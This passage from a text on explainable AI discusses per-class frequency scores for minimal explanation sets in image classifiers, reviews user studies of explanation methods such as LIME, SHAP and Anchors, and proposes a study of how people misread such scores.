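Frequencies should be reported separately for each class, since set sizes can vary widely between classes. For Inception v3, the average subset covered 40% of the image for English foxhounds but only 1.1% for bearskin hats. In a combined map of pixel frequencies, the average foxhound image would contribute about 36 times as many pixels as the average bearskin image.

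### Do people understand the scores?

There seem to be no published user studies of minimal explanation sets or frequency scores. The closest is *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (2026), in which people classified examples with the help of explanations from a logic program. Leaving out irrelevant details significantly reduced mental effort, and grouping details together significantly improved understanding. If this also holds for neural networks, removing unnecessary features makes an explanation easier to read, but merging related features may do more to help people understand it.

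*Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (2025) lists several larger studies of related methods. One asked 1,324 people about logic-style explanations and measured trust, confidence, preferences and perception of accuracy. Another compared LIME, SHAP and Anchors with three machine-learning experts and 161 other people, and measured preference and confidence, among other things. These measures show whether people like and trust an explanation, but people who trust a ranking may still misread it.

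A useful study would test for the misreadings that seem most likely. It could show participants the scores for a rule they haven't seen, such as the loan rule, and ask whether changing one feature alone would change the decision. For the approved applicant (1,1,1,1), the right answer is yes for x1 and no for x2. Someone who reads x2's score of 0.5 as a 50% chance that changing x2 would change the decision would get this wrong. Other groups could see a single minimal explanation set, the full list of sets or the contrastive sets instead, to test whether the scores help people more than the sets do.
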